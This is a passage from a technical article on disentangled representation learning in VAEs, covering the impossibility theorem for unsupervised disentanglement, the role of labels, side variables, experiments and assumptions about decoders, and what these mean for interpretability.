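Each has variance $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. Their covariance is $\tfrac12(\mathrm{Var}\,z_2 - \mathrm{Var}\,z_1) = 0$, and since they are jointly normal, they are independent. They therefore have the same distribution as the original pair, but each depends equally on size and darkness.

A second decoder can undo the rotation before drawing:

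$$g'(z_1', z_2') = g\!\left(\frac{z_1' - z_2'}{\sqrt2},\; \frac{z_1' + z_2'}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

For example, a circle with size 1.2 and darkness −0.4 has new values of 0.57 and −1.13. The second decoder converts them back to 1.2 and −0.4 and draws the same circle. Both models produce every picture with the same probability, so even an unlimited number of pictures isn't enough to determine which model generated them. A method that uses only pictures must therefore produce the same representation in both cases, and in at least one of them that representation is entangled. The second decoder needs no special design, because a network can include the rotation in the weights of its first layer.

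Changing the prior might seem to solve the problem. If size and darkness are uniform between 0 and 1, their possible values fill a square. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which the new variables are no longer independent. But a neural network isn't limited to rotations, and Locatello and colleagues extend the proof to any independent continuous variables in three steps:

1. Replace each variable by its percentile and then by the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution. This treats each variable separately, so nothing gets mixed.
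2. Rotate the resulting normal variables with a matrix that has no zeros, so that every new variable depends on every old one.
3. Reverse the first step, which restores the original distributions.

If size and darkness are uniform variables, a circle with size 0.9 and darkness 0.5 has the values 1.28 and 0 on the normal scale. The rotation turns these into 0.91 and −0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.18. The new variables are also independent and uniform, but each depends on both size and darkness. Infinitely many rotations are suitable, so there are infinitely many such models.

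The theorem covers only priors whose variables are independent. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result when the variables are dependent, which would leave even more models to choose from.

### Training 12,600 models

The same paper tested how much this matters in practice. The researchers trained six VAE-based methods on seven data sets, with six strengths of the extra penalty and 50 random seeds for each combination. A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights. They scored the resulting 12,600 models with six metrics.

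No method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the other 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, a poor setting with a lucky seed scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one.

This matters because the metrics can identify the lucky runs only if the true factors are known, and people who want to discover those factors don't have them. The researchers therefore tried to select models by quantities that require no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the evidence lower bound, but none was reliable.

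They also tried to reuse settings that had worked elsewhere. A setting chosen for its score on one data set did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 59% of the time on another data set, compared with about 50% by chance. When the metric changed as well, the figure was 55%. Even when the data set and metric stayed the same and only the random seed changed, it was 81%.

The methods optimise for latent variables that are uncorrelated when sampled from the encoder's distributions, and the heavier penalties did make these samples less correlated. But people normally use the encoder's means, and with most methods the means became more correlated as the penalty increased.

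Many researchers had hoped that disentangled variables would let later systems learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to recover the true factors from each representation, and compared their accuracy after 100 labelled examples with their accuracy after 10,000. Classifiers trained on representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably need fewer examples. They tended to be more accurate on dSprites and its variants, but possibly only because some metrics also give higher scores to representations that contain more information.

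The researchers warn against reading too much into this, since few of their models were well disentangled. They also didn't test whether disentangled variables help people understand a prediction, the benefit Baudart and colleagues had in mind. The data were mostly simple generated images, and every model had the same architecture. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), covers more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reaches the same conclusions.

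### Assumptions in the encoder and in the data

The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible source of data, but as Locatello and colleagues point out, a method could still succeed on a particular one. The theorem shows that success requires an inductive bias, an assumption built into the method that favours some solutions over others, and that this assumption has to suit the data.

VAEs do have such a bias. The aligned and rotated decoders give every picture the same probability, but training maximises a lower bound on that probability. The bound is lower for the rotated decoder because an encoder with separate standard deviations can't represent the correlated errors. In the example with position and size, the difference was 0.96.

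The bias helps only if it favours the directions people care about. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, showed that the standard data sets happen to meet this condition. They altered each picture slightly, which left the factors intact but changed how the pixels varied across the data set. The leading VAE-based methods then failed to separate the factors, while a method of a different type did as well as before.

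This is a serious problem when such variables are used in explanations. In a collection of chest X-rays, the make of the scanner may affect far more pixels than a small tumour. The training objective of a β-VAE would then favour using a variable for the scanner and none for the tumour.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers largely accepted that disentanglement requires assumptions and studied which ones produce it. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes finding suitable assumptions as a central challenge for the field. It proposes expressing the assumption as a replaceable rule for which combinations of latent variables are valid, so that the same system can separate either the attributes of an object or the objects in a scene.

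Simon and colleagues tested the explanation based on the encoder by replacing the encoder's separate normal distributions with a more flexible distribution that can represent correlated errors. They left the rest of the β-VAE unchanged. If the pressure towards independence separated the factors, this change should have helped, because the flexible version can match the independent prior more closely. Instead, all five metrics fell on both data sets. The MIG dropped from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites and from 0.23 to 0.06 on 3DShapes.

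They conclude that the important property is that each factor changes the picture in its own direction, and they prove that this property can make the factors identifiable under further assumptions. They present this as a challenge to the belief that disentanglement without labels is impossible, but it is better described as a way around the impossibility theorem, because the theorem applies to arbitrary models and their proof excludes most of those from the start. The proof does not establish whether real concepts satisfy its assumptions.

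*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024; revised April 2026) explains why VAEs disentangle only some of the time. An encoder with a separate standard deviation for each latent variable encourages the right structure in the decoder, but only approximately, on average, and in the regions the encoder uses. A larger $\beta$ widens those regions. In Allen's experiments on dSprites, disentanglement broadly increased with $\beta$ when the encoder had separate standard deviations, but showed no clear trend when it could represent correlated errors.

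Labels may matter more than any of these design choices. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) measured how easily a simple linear method could read the arrangement of atoms from models of molecules and materials, after removing what the chemical composition explained. The models' training targets mattered more than the symmetries built into their architecture. This setting is easier than the theorem's because the researchers already knew which factors they were looking for. But the same is true of the 2017 work by Siddharth and colleagues that Baudart and colleagues cited as grounds for hope. Its models learned from partly labeled data, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to them.

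## Labels and assumptions that tie latent variables to concepts

The most direct way to make a latent variable represent a digit is to label some of the training images with the correct digit. *Learning Disentangled Representations with Semi-Supervised Deep Generative Models* (Siddharth, Paige and colleagues, 2017) did this with a VAE, and Baudart and colleagues cited it as grounds for hope.

### Naming some variables and leaving the rest

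Siddharth and colleagues propose partially specified models, which lie between a hand-built model such as the lawn network and an ordinary VAE. The modeller names the few variables that people understand and care about and leaves the remaining variation to unnamed variables and neural networks.

Their model of handwritten digits has a named variable $y$, which takes one of ten values, and a list of unnamed continuous variables $z$ for everything else, such as the pen and the writer's style:

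$$p(x, y, z) = p(y)\,p(z)\,p(x \mid y, z).$$

To generate an image, the model draws a digit, draws a style independently of it, and passes both to the decoder. The encoder first gives a probability for each of the ten digits, $q(y \mid x)$, and then infers the style for a given digit, $q(z \mid x, y)$. The inferred style has to depend on the digit because the same strokes could be a 1 with a long serif or a 7 with a short bar.

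This structure doesn't give $y$ its meaning. Without labels, the ten values could divide the images in any way that helps to reconstruct them. For example, upright and slanted 1s might get separate values, while 4s and 9s share one. Siddharth, Paige and colleagues had acknowledged a year earlier, in the workshop paper *Inducing Interpretable Representations with Variational Autoencoders*, that no structure of this kind guarantees that the variables will play their intended roles without supervision. Training with labels penalizes the model for grouping the images by anything other than the digit, and the labels also determine which value of $y$ stands for which digit.

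### Learning from labelled and unlabelled images

Training maximises a sum over both kinds of image:

$$\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \mathcal{L}(x) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{\text{labelled}} \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{sup}}(x, y).$$

For an unlabelled image, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual evidence lower bound, and the encoder has to infer both the digit and the style. For a labelled image, only the style is unknown:

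$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{sup}}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x,y)}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x,y,z)}{q(z\mid x,y)}\right] + \alpha \log q(y\mid x).$$

The expectation trains the decoder to draw a 7 when $y$ is 7. Because $q(y \mid x)$ doesn't appear in the expectation, the last term is needed to train the encoder to recognise a 7. This term increases with the probability the encoder gives the correct label. With $\alpha$ at 50, a value from the digit experiments, raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.9 adds $50 \ln 4.5$, or about 75, to the objective.

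The number $\gamma$ sets the weight of each labelled image. When only 100 of the 50,000 images were labelled, giving those 100 somewhat more weight improved accuracy on new images, but too much weight led to overfitting.

Some models need the encoder to infer the style before the digit. The formula then requires styles drawn from $q(z \mid x, y)$, which the encoder can't produce directly. Importance sampling, which Baudart and colleagues used for the coin, solves this problem. The software draws styles without using the label, then weights each style by the probability of the correct digit given that style. If the label is 7 and three sampled styles give it probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, those styles receive 50%, 33% and 17% of the weight in the average. This allowed Siddharth and colleagues to use the same objective for models with many patterns of dependence.

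### Digits, house numbers and faces

They compared their results with those of an earlier partly supervised VAE by Kingma and colleagues. The photographs of house numbers come from Google Street View.

| Images | Labels | Error | Error of the earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (50,000) | 100 | 9.7% | 12.0% |
| | 600 | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| | 1,000 | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| | 3,000 | 1.6% | 3.9% |
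| House numbers (70,000) | 1,000 | 38.9% | 36.0% |
| | 3,000 | 29.1% | – |

With 100 labels, about ten per digit, $y$ matched the digit in roughly nine out of ten handwritten images. With 3,000 labels, it was still wrong for more than a quarter of the house numbers. The variable has the same name and the same place in the model in both cases, but it matches the concept much better for the handwritten digits.

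These figures are dated, and they were not outstanding even when they were published. NIPS put its three reviews of *Learning Disentangled Representations with Semi-Supervised Deep Generative Models* (2017) online. One reviewer called the experiments weak, pointed to much stronger published results on handwritten digits, and complained that the paper ignored three years of work on similar models. Another suspected that the comparison on faces was too easy.

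All three reviewers thought that the new model did worse than the old one on handwritten digits, and two said that it did better on house numbers. The published table shows the opposite on both datasets. The reviewers had probably seen earlier figures, since the workshop paper by Siddharth and colleagues reports 12.2% for 100 handwritten labels and 30.3% for 1,000 house-number labels. The ranking of the two models is therefore not very reliable.

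The third reviewer, who was positive overall, observed that the separation came mainly from the labels, whereas other work on disentanglement tried to get it from the model's own biases. The paper is good evidence that a few labels can give a variable a meaning, but its approach is unlikely to help when nobody knows the concepts in advance.

In the face experiment, the named variables were the person's identity, out of 38 people, and the direction of the light. With labels for every image, the error was 1.9% for identity and 3.1% for lighting. With only six labelled images of each person, the error rose to 3.5% for identity and 17.6% for lighting. Labels can therefore make one variable in a model reliable while leaving another much less reliable.

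An error rate measures whether $y$ tracks the digit, but not whether $z$ also encodes it. To test this, Siddharth and colleagues inferred an image's style $z$, kept it fixed and changed $y$ from one digit to another. After training with 100 labels, the decoder drew the different digits in similar handwriting. This is an intervention on the model, although they judged the result by eye.

The ten style variables in that model were not named individually. Their prior is normal, so the rotation problem from factor analysis still applies to them. "Style" is a reasonable name for the whole group, but nothing makes one variable stand for slant and another for thickness.

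### What can replace labels

Labels take time to collect, and a scientist may want to discover factors that nobody has named. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) gives the example of gene expression. The measurements are the activity levels of many genes in each cell, and a latent variable might represent a gene program, a set of genes whose activity rises and falls together. A model can generate realistic cell data without any of its variables matching a real program.

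Causal representation learning tries to recover both the latent variables and the causal relations between them. Moran and Aragam explain that this requires either restricting the form of the model or collecting richer data, for example from cells under several conditions. They favour building interpretable models in this way over explaining a network after it is trained, because those explanations may not reflect what the network computes.

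Researchers know several restrictions that identify the factors in factor analysis. In the linear model, it is enough for the factors to be independent and for at most one of them to be normally distributed, because rotating independent non-normal factors makes them dependent. These conditions are not enough with a flexible decoder, which can mix non-normal variables and still keep them independent, as the previous section showed.

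Another restriction uses anchor features, which are measurements that depend on only one factor. If each gene program has at least two genes that respond to no other program, a rotation would make those genes depend on several factors, which the restriction rules out. Researchers don't need to know the anchor genes in advance, because software can find them from the covariances under some further assumptions. Topic models use a similar assumption about words that occur in only one topic.

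Biologists could test a proposed anchor by activating other programs and checking that the gene doesn't respond. The assumption fits images less well, because the same pixel can show different objects in different images.

Even when such methods succeed, they usually do not determine the order or sign of the variables, as in factor analysis. They usually do not determine the scale either, so a variable for size could measure area instead of width. People still have to find out what each variable represents, but they can compare it with one concept at a time instead of separating a mixture of concepts.

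### Data from several known sources

Suppose two artists draw the circles from the previous section, and the data include who drew each one. Size and darkness are independent in both artists' work. For the first artist, both have a variance of 1. For the second, size has a variance of 4 and darkness has a variance of 1.

Rotating the two variables by 45 degrees gives a new pair whose covariance is again half the difference between the original variances. This is zero for the first artist, so that artist's work can't reveal the rotation. For the second artist it is $\tfrac12(1 - 4) = -1.5$, a correlation of −0.6. A model whose latent variables must be independent within each artist's work therefore can't use the rotated pair.

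The artist's name is a side variable. It doesn't specify the size or darkness of any particular circle, but it rules out a mixture that the pictures alone would allow. The name helps only because the artists differ in the right way. If the second artist varied both properties four times as much, the covariance would be zero for both artists, and knowing the artist wouldn't help. Ruling out all the mixtures that a neural network could produce takes more variety than this.

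Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove a general result of this kind, with each image's class as the side variable. In their example, sharks and turtles both live in the ocean, but sharks are predators with sleek bodies and turtles have shells. Comparing the two classes separates the traits only sharks have from all the turtles' traits, and the shell from all the sharks' traits. It doesn't separate "predator" from "sleek body", because sharks have both and turtles have neither. Adding anglerfish, which are predators without sleek bodies, would help separate them.

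If the classes differ enough from one another, the theorem guarantees that every concept that depends on the class can be recovered, up to the order of the concepts and a separate transformation of each. Concepts that don't depend on the class, such as lighting, need a further condition. The theory still gives guarantees for some concepts when the classes are too similar to separate the others.

The result depends on several assumptions:

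- Each picture must come from only one combination of concepts. A photograph of a fin above the water breaks this assumption, because it doesn't show the shape of the body.
- The concepts must be independent within each class. Zheng and colleagues give wings and feathers as an example of concepts that are related but become independent once we know the animal is a bird. That seems doubtful if the variables are lengths, because birds with longer wings also tend to have longer feathers.
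- The learned model must connect the classes to the concepts with no more links than there really are, which training encourages by penalising links.

Researchers can count the classes, but to check which concepts each class involves, or the independence within classes, they would have to measure the concepts in a sample of images. Those measurements would be the same kind of labels that the method was supposed to replace.

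### Pairs of examples and experiments

Pairs of pictures that differ in only a few factors can also help tie latent variables to concepts. Suppose two drawings show the same circle, but it is one unit larger in the second. The true variables, size and darkness, change by 1 and 0, while the rotated ones change by 0.71 and −0.71. If the model may change only one latent variable between the drawings, it can't use the rotated variables. The data must also include pairs in which only the darkness changes, particularly if the decoder is flexible enough to mix the variables in other ways.

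Researchers can make such pairs by, for example, changing the colours of a photograph. The assumption is then easy to check, because they know what the software altered. But such a change often affects several properties at once. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) describes work that uses altered copies of images to separate "content", which stays the same, from "style", which changes. This separates the two groups of variables but not the variables within each group. Consecutive video frames also form pairs, but someone has to inspect them to find out how much changed, and the light may change at the same time as a car moves.

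Experiments go further because they change the thing being studied. In Perturb-seq, biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch off, weaken or activate chosen genes, then measure gene activity in each cell. If changing one gene lowers gene program A by one unit and doesn't affect program B, the variables made by rotating A and B 45 degrees both shift, by −0.71 and 0.71. A model that assumes each experiment shifts only one of two independent programs therefore can't use the rotated variables.

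Experiments can also show which program affects the other. If A activates B, suppressing A should lower both, while suppressing B should leave A unchanged. But once the model allows such effects, a single experiment is not enough, because a shift in both variables could mean either that the experiment acted on a mixture or that one program affects the other.

The laboratory knows which gene it targeted, so that part of the assumption is easy to check, but it doesn't know whether the gene belongs to a single program. A drug may also act on many programs at once. In other fields the experiments are impossible, since a hospital, for example, can't give patients a disease to see which latent variable of an X-ray model changes.

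Simon and colleagues suggest separating the factors first and working out their causal order later, with a few experiments if necessary. This seems sensible for describing what a model has inferred. "The patient is older and has higher blood pressure" can be useful even before anyone knows how much of the blood pressure is due to age.

### Factors that affect different pixels

Instead of using richer data, researchers can make assumptions about how the latent variables affect the data. Matthes and colleagues call two latent variables mechanistically independent if they affect the data in sufficiently separate ways, even if the variables are strongly correlated.

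Their strictest version requires that no pixel depends on two factors. In symbols, for every pixel $n$ and every pair of factors $i$ and $j$ with one variable each,

$$\frac{\partial g_n}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial g_n}{\partial z_j} = 0,$$

where $g$ is the process that turns factors into a picture. Consider pictures of a horizontal black bar with slightly blurred ends. Moving the left end changes only the pixels near that end, and moving the right end changes only the pixels near the other. The positions of the two ends meet the requirement even if the bar's length hardly varies, which makes them highly correlated. Mixing them would give variables that each move both ends, so a model that meets the requirement can't mix them.

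Real photographs break this rule all the time. A shadow, a reflection or one object partly hiding another makes the same pixels depend on two objects. Matthes and colleagues therefore consider three weaker versions:

- **Partial overlap.** Two factors may affect some of the same pixels, as long as neither affects all the pixels that the other does. This fails for an object that is visible only through its reflection in another.
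- **A sparsity gap.** The true factors must need fewer connections to the pixels than any mixture of them would.
- **Separate contributions.** In the simplest case, the picture must be a sum of parts, each produced by one factor. Semi-transparent objects can satisfy this if their colours add exactly, but partly hidden objects generally don't.

When each factor has one variable, the sparsity gap holds as long as the factors overlap by less than half. Suppose two factors each affect ten pixels and share four. A mixture of the two would affect 16 pixels, or 12 if their effects cancelled perfectly on all four shared pixels, which is still more than the original ten. If they shared six pixels, the same cancellation would leave only eight, and the mixture could be the simpler description.

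Matthes and colleagues prove that, under each version and some technical conditions, a model meeting the same requirement recovers the factors up to their order and an invertible transformation of each. The theorem for partial overlap needs additional conditions, including that the learned model has no more connections than the true process. The factors must also vary freely enough, and none may consist of smaller independent parts.

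A factor can contain several variables, which limits how much the result helps with explanation. If each factor is an object in a scene, the theorem implies that the model can separate the cup from the plate. But the cup's position, shape and colour all belong to the same factor, and the model may mix them in any way that loses no information.

The assumptions can at least be compared with real pictures, where anyone can see one object hiding another, but they are harder to enforce during training. Nobody has a practical way to optimise the sparsity gap directly, so Matthes and colleagues tested a penalty that grows when several factors influence the same output. On artificial data with two, three or five factors, the penalty worked well when the overlap was small, but training settled on a bad solution more often as the overlap grew.

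### Factors that change the picture in perpendicular directions

Simon and colleagues allow factors to affect the same pixels, provided their effects are perpendicular:

$$\sum_n \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j} = 0.$$

Here $f$ turns the factors into a picture. The products may be positive for some pixels and negative for others, as long as they add up to zero.

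The centre and the width of the black bar satisfy this condition because their effects on the pixels are perpendicular. Moving the bar to the right darkens pixels at its right end and lightens pixels at its left end, while widening it darkens pixels at both ends. Multiplying the two changes at each pixel gives positive products on the right and negative products on the left, which cancel when added. But moving the left end and moving the right end also have perpendicular effects, because they change different pixels. So the condition alone can't determine whether the factors are "centre and width" or "left end and right end".

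Matthes and colleagues had made the same point more generally. They note that without an assumption about the distribution of the factors, perpendicular effects leave at least an affine ambiguity, which allows rotations, even in a much more restricted class of models. Simon and colleagues add the assumption that each factor has a limited range and that every combination of the factors' values is possible.

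Suppose the centre of the bar can be anywhere from 2 to 8 cm and, wherever it is, the width can be anything from 1 to 4 cm. Centre and width then satisfy the new assumption, but the two ends don't, because they are never more than 4 cm apart. The left end can't be at 2 cm while the right end is at 8 cm, for example. The theorem therefore selects centre and width. For the same pictures, the strictest rule of Matthes and colleagues selects the two ends, because centre and width both affect the pixels at each end.

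Both results are mathematically correct, and people use both descriptions. Each theorem shows that only one set of variables fits its definition of a factor, but not that a particular person has that set in mind.

Simon and colleagues describe a ball on a field. Its position can be given by two distances along the sides, or by a distance and an angle from the centre. In either pair, changing one number moves the ball at right angles to the direction it moves when the other changes. On a field of 100 by 60 metres, a ball can be 40 metres from the centre towards a goal but not directly towards a sideline, which is only 30 metres away. Some combinations of distance and angle are therefore impossible, so the theorem selects the distances along the sides. On a curved section of running track, it would instead select the distance from the centre of the curve and the angle.

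The theorem shows that the factors can be recovered up to their order and a separate transformation of each, even if they are correlated. A second version drops the assumption of limited ranges but requires the factors to be independent, with at most one normally distributed. Neither version covers several independent normal factors, the simplest case of the impossibility theorem.

In experiments with 3, 6 or 9 factors, Simon and colleagues trained 720 models, half of them with a penalty that encouraged perpendicular effects. All the models fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. Those with it often recovered them almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were correlated. These results support the mathematics, but the researchers generated the data to satisfy the assumptions. They say enforcing the condition efficiently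 on high-dimensional data is an open problem.

### Checking the assumptions on real data

Simon and colleagues say that the perpendicularity condition defines a meaningful factor and doesn't need to be verified in a given data set. That protects the theorem from counterexamples, but it means a familiar concept may not count as a factor. For example, the brightness of a lamp and the paleness of the wall behind it are different concepts, but turning up the lamp and painting the wall a lighter colour both brighten many of the same pixels. When the two changes are multiplied pixel by pixel, the products are mostly positive and don't cancel, so the changes aren't perpendicular.

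The condition is easy to test approximately for concepts that people can control. A researcher could photograph the wall, then photograph it again with the lamp turned up slightly, and again with the original light but a slightly paler wall. The researcher would then multiply the two changes from the first photograph pixel by pixel and add up the products to see whether the effects are perpendicular. This test requires knowing the concepts already, and it checks the condition for only one combination of light and wall color.

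The proof also uses a stronger technical condition that such photographs wouldn't test. Roughly, if the relationship between the directions of two models' factors doesn't change when each factor is varied separately, it must not change when several are varied together. Simon and colleagues justify this by arguing that an effect that belongs to a group of factors should also belong to at least one factor in the group.

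The assumption that all combinations of factors are possible is easier to understand, but a finite data set can't confirm it. Simon and colleagues use altitude and temperature as an example. High places are usually colder, but a heated room on a mountain breaks the pattern, so all combinations are possible in principle. A collection of outdoor photographs may contain no such rooms. If one factor completely determines another in the data, we can't separate them using the pictures alone. The assumption still holds if some combinations are merely rare, say 10% instead of 50%.

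Rare combinations also matter in practice. Suppose a training set contains hardly any large, pale circles, and one latent variable tracks size almost perfectly across the data while another tracks darkness. When a user sets the first to "large" and the second to "pale", the decoder may draw a dark circle because it has had little training on that combination. The user then can't change size and darkness independently, even though the two variables look separate when a researcher compares them with labels.

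An intervention that includes such unusual combinations would expose the problem. In the model of faces, researchers could change the lighting variable and check whether a separate face recognition system still identifies the same person.

### From a separate variable to an explanation

Most of the evidence here compares variables with true factors or known labels, which doesn't show whether the variables help people understand a prediction. The pictures that Siddharth and colleagues generated come closest to showing this, and the third reviewer thought they showed clearly how named variables let people probe a model. But a reader who recognises the same handwriting in ten generated digits already knows what the variables are supposed to do.

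A stricter test would give people the inferred variables for new images and ask them to predict what the model would do if one variable changed. A comparison group would get equally accurate variables that mix the factors the first group's variables separate. If the first group predicted better, separating the factors would have helped. The test would also reveal a variable that is separate from the others but has no familiar name, because people would find it hard to say what changing it does.

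Even a good result on such a test would apply only to the latent variables, not to the networks around them. Suppose the digit model assigns a 94% probability to an image being a 7 and infers that the writing slants strongly to the right. A person can check both inferences against the image and correct them if they are wrong, as with a concept bottleneck model. But the reason the model inferred a 7 instead of a 1 depends on the encoder. The network that Siddharth and colleagues used for handwritten digits has hidden layers of 512 units, so there are 401,408 weights between the pixels and the first layer alone.

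Labelling all 50,000 images would probably make the inferred digit more accurate, but it wouldn't give any of the network's weights a meaning. The assumptions about decoders don't do that either, because they restrict how the picture changes with each latent variable, not how the weights produce that change.
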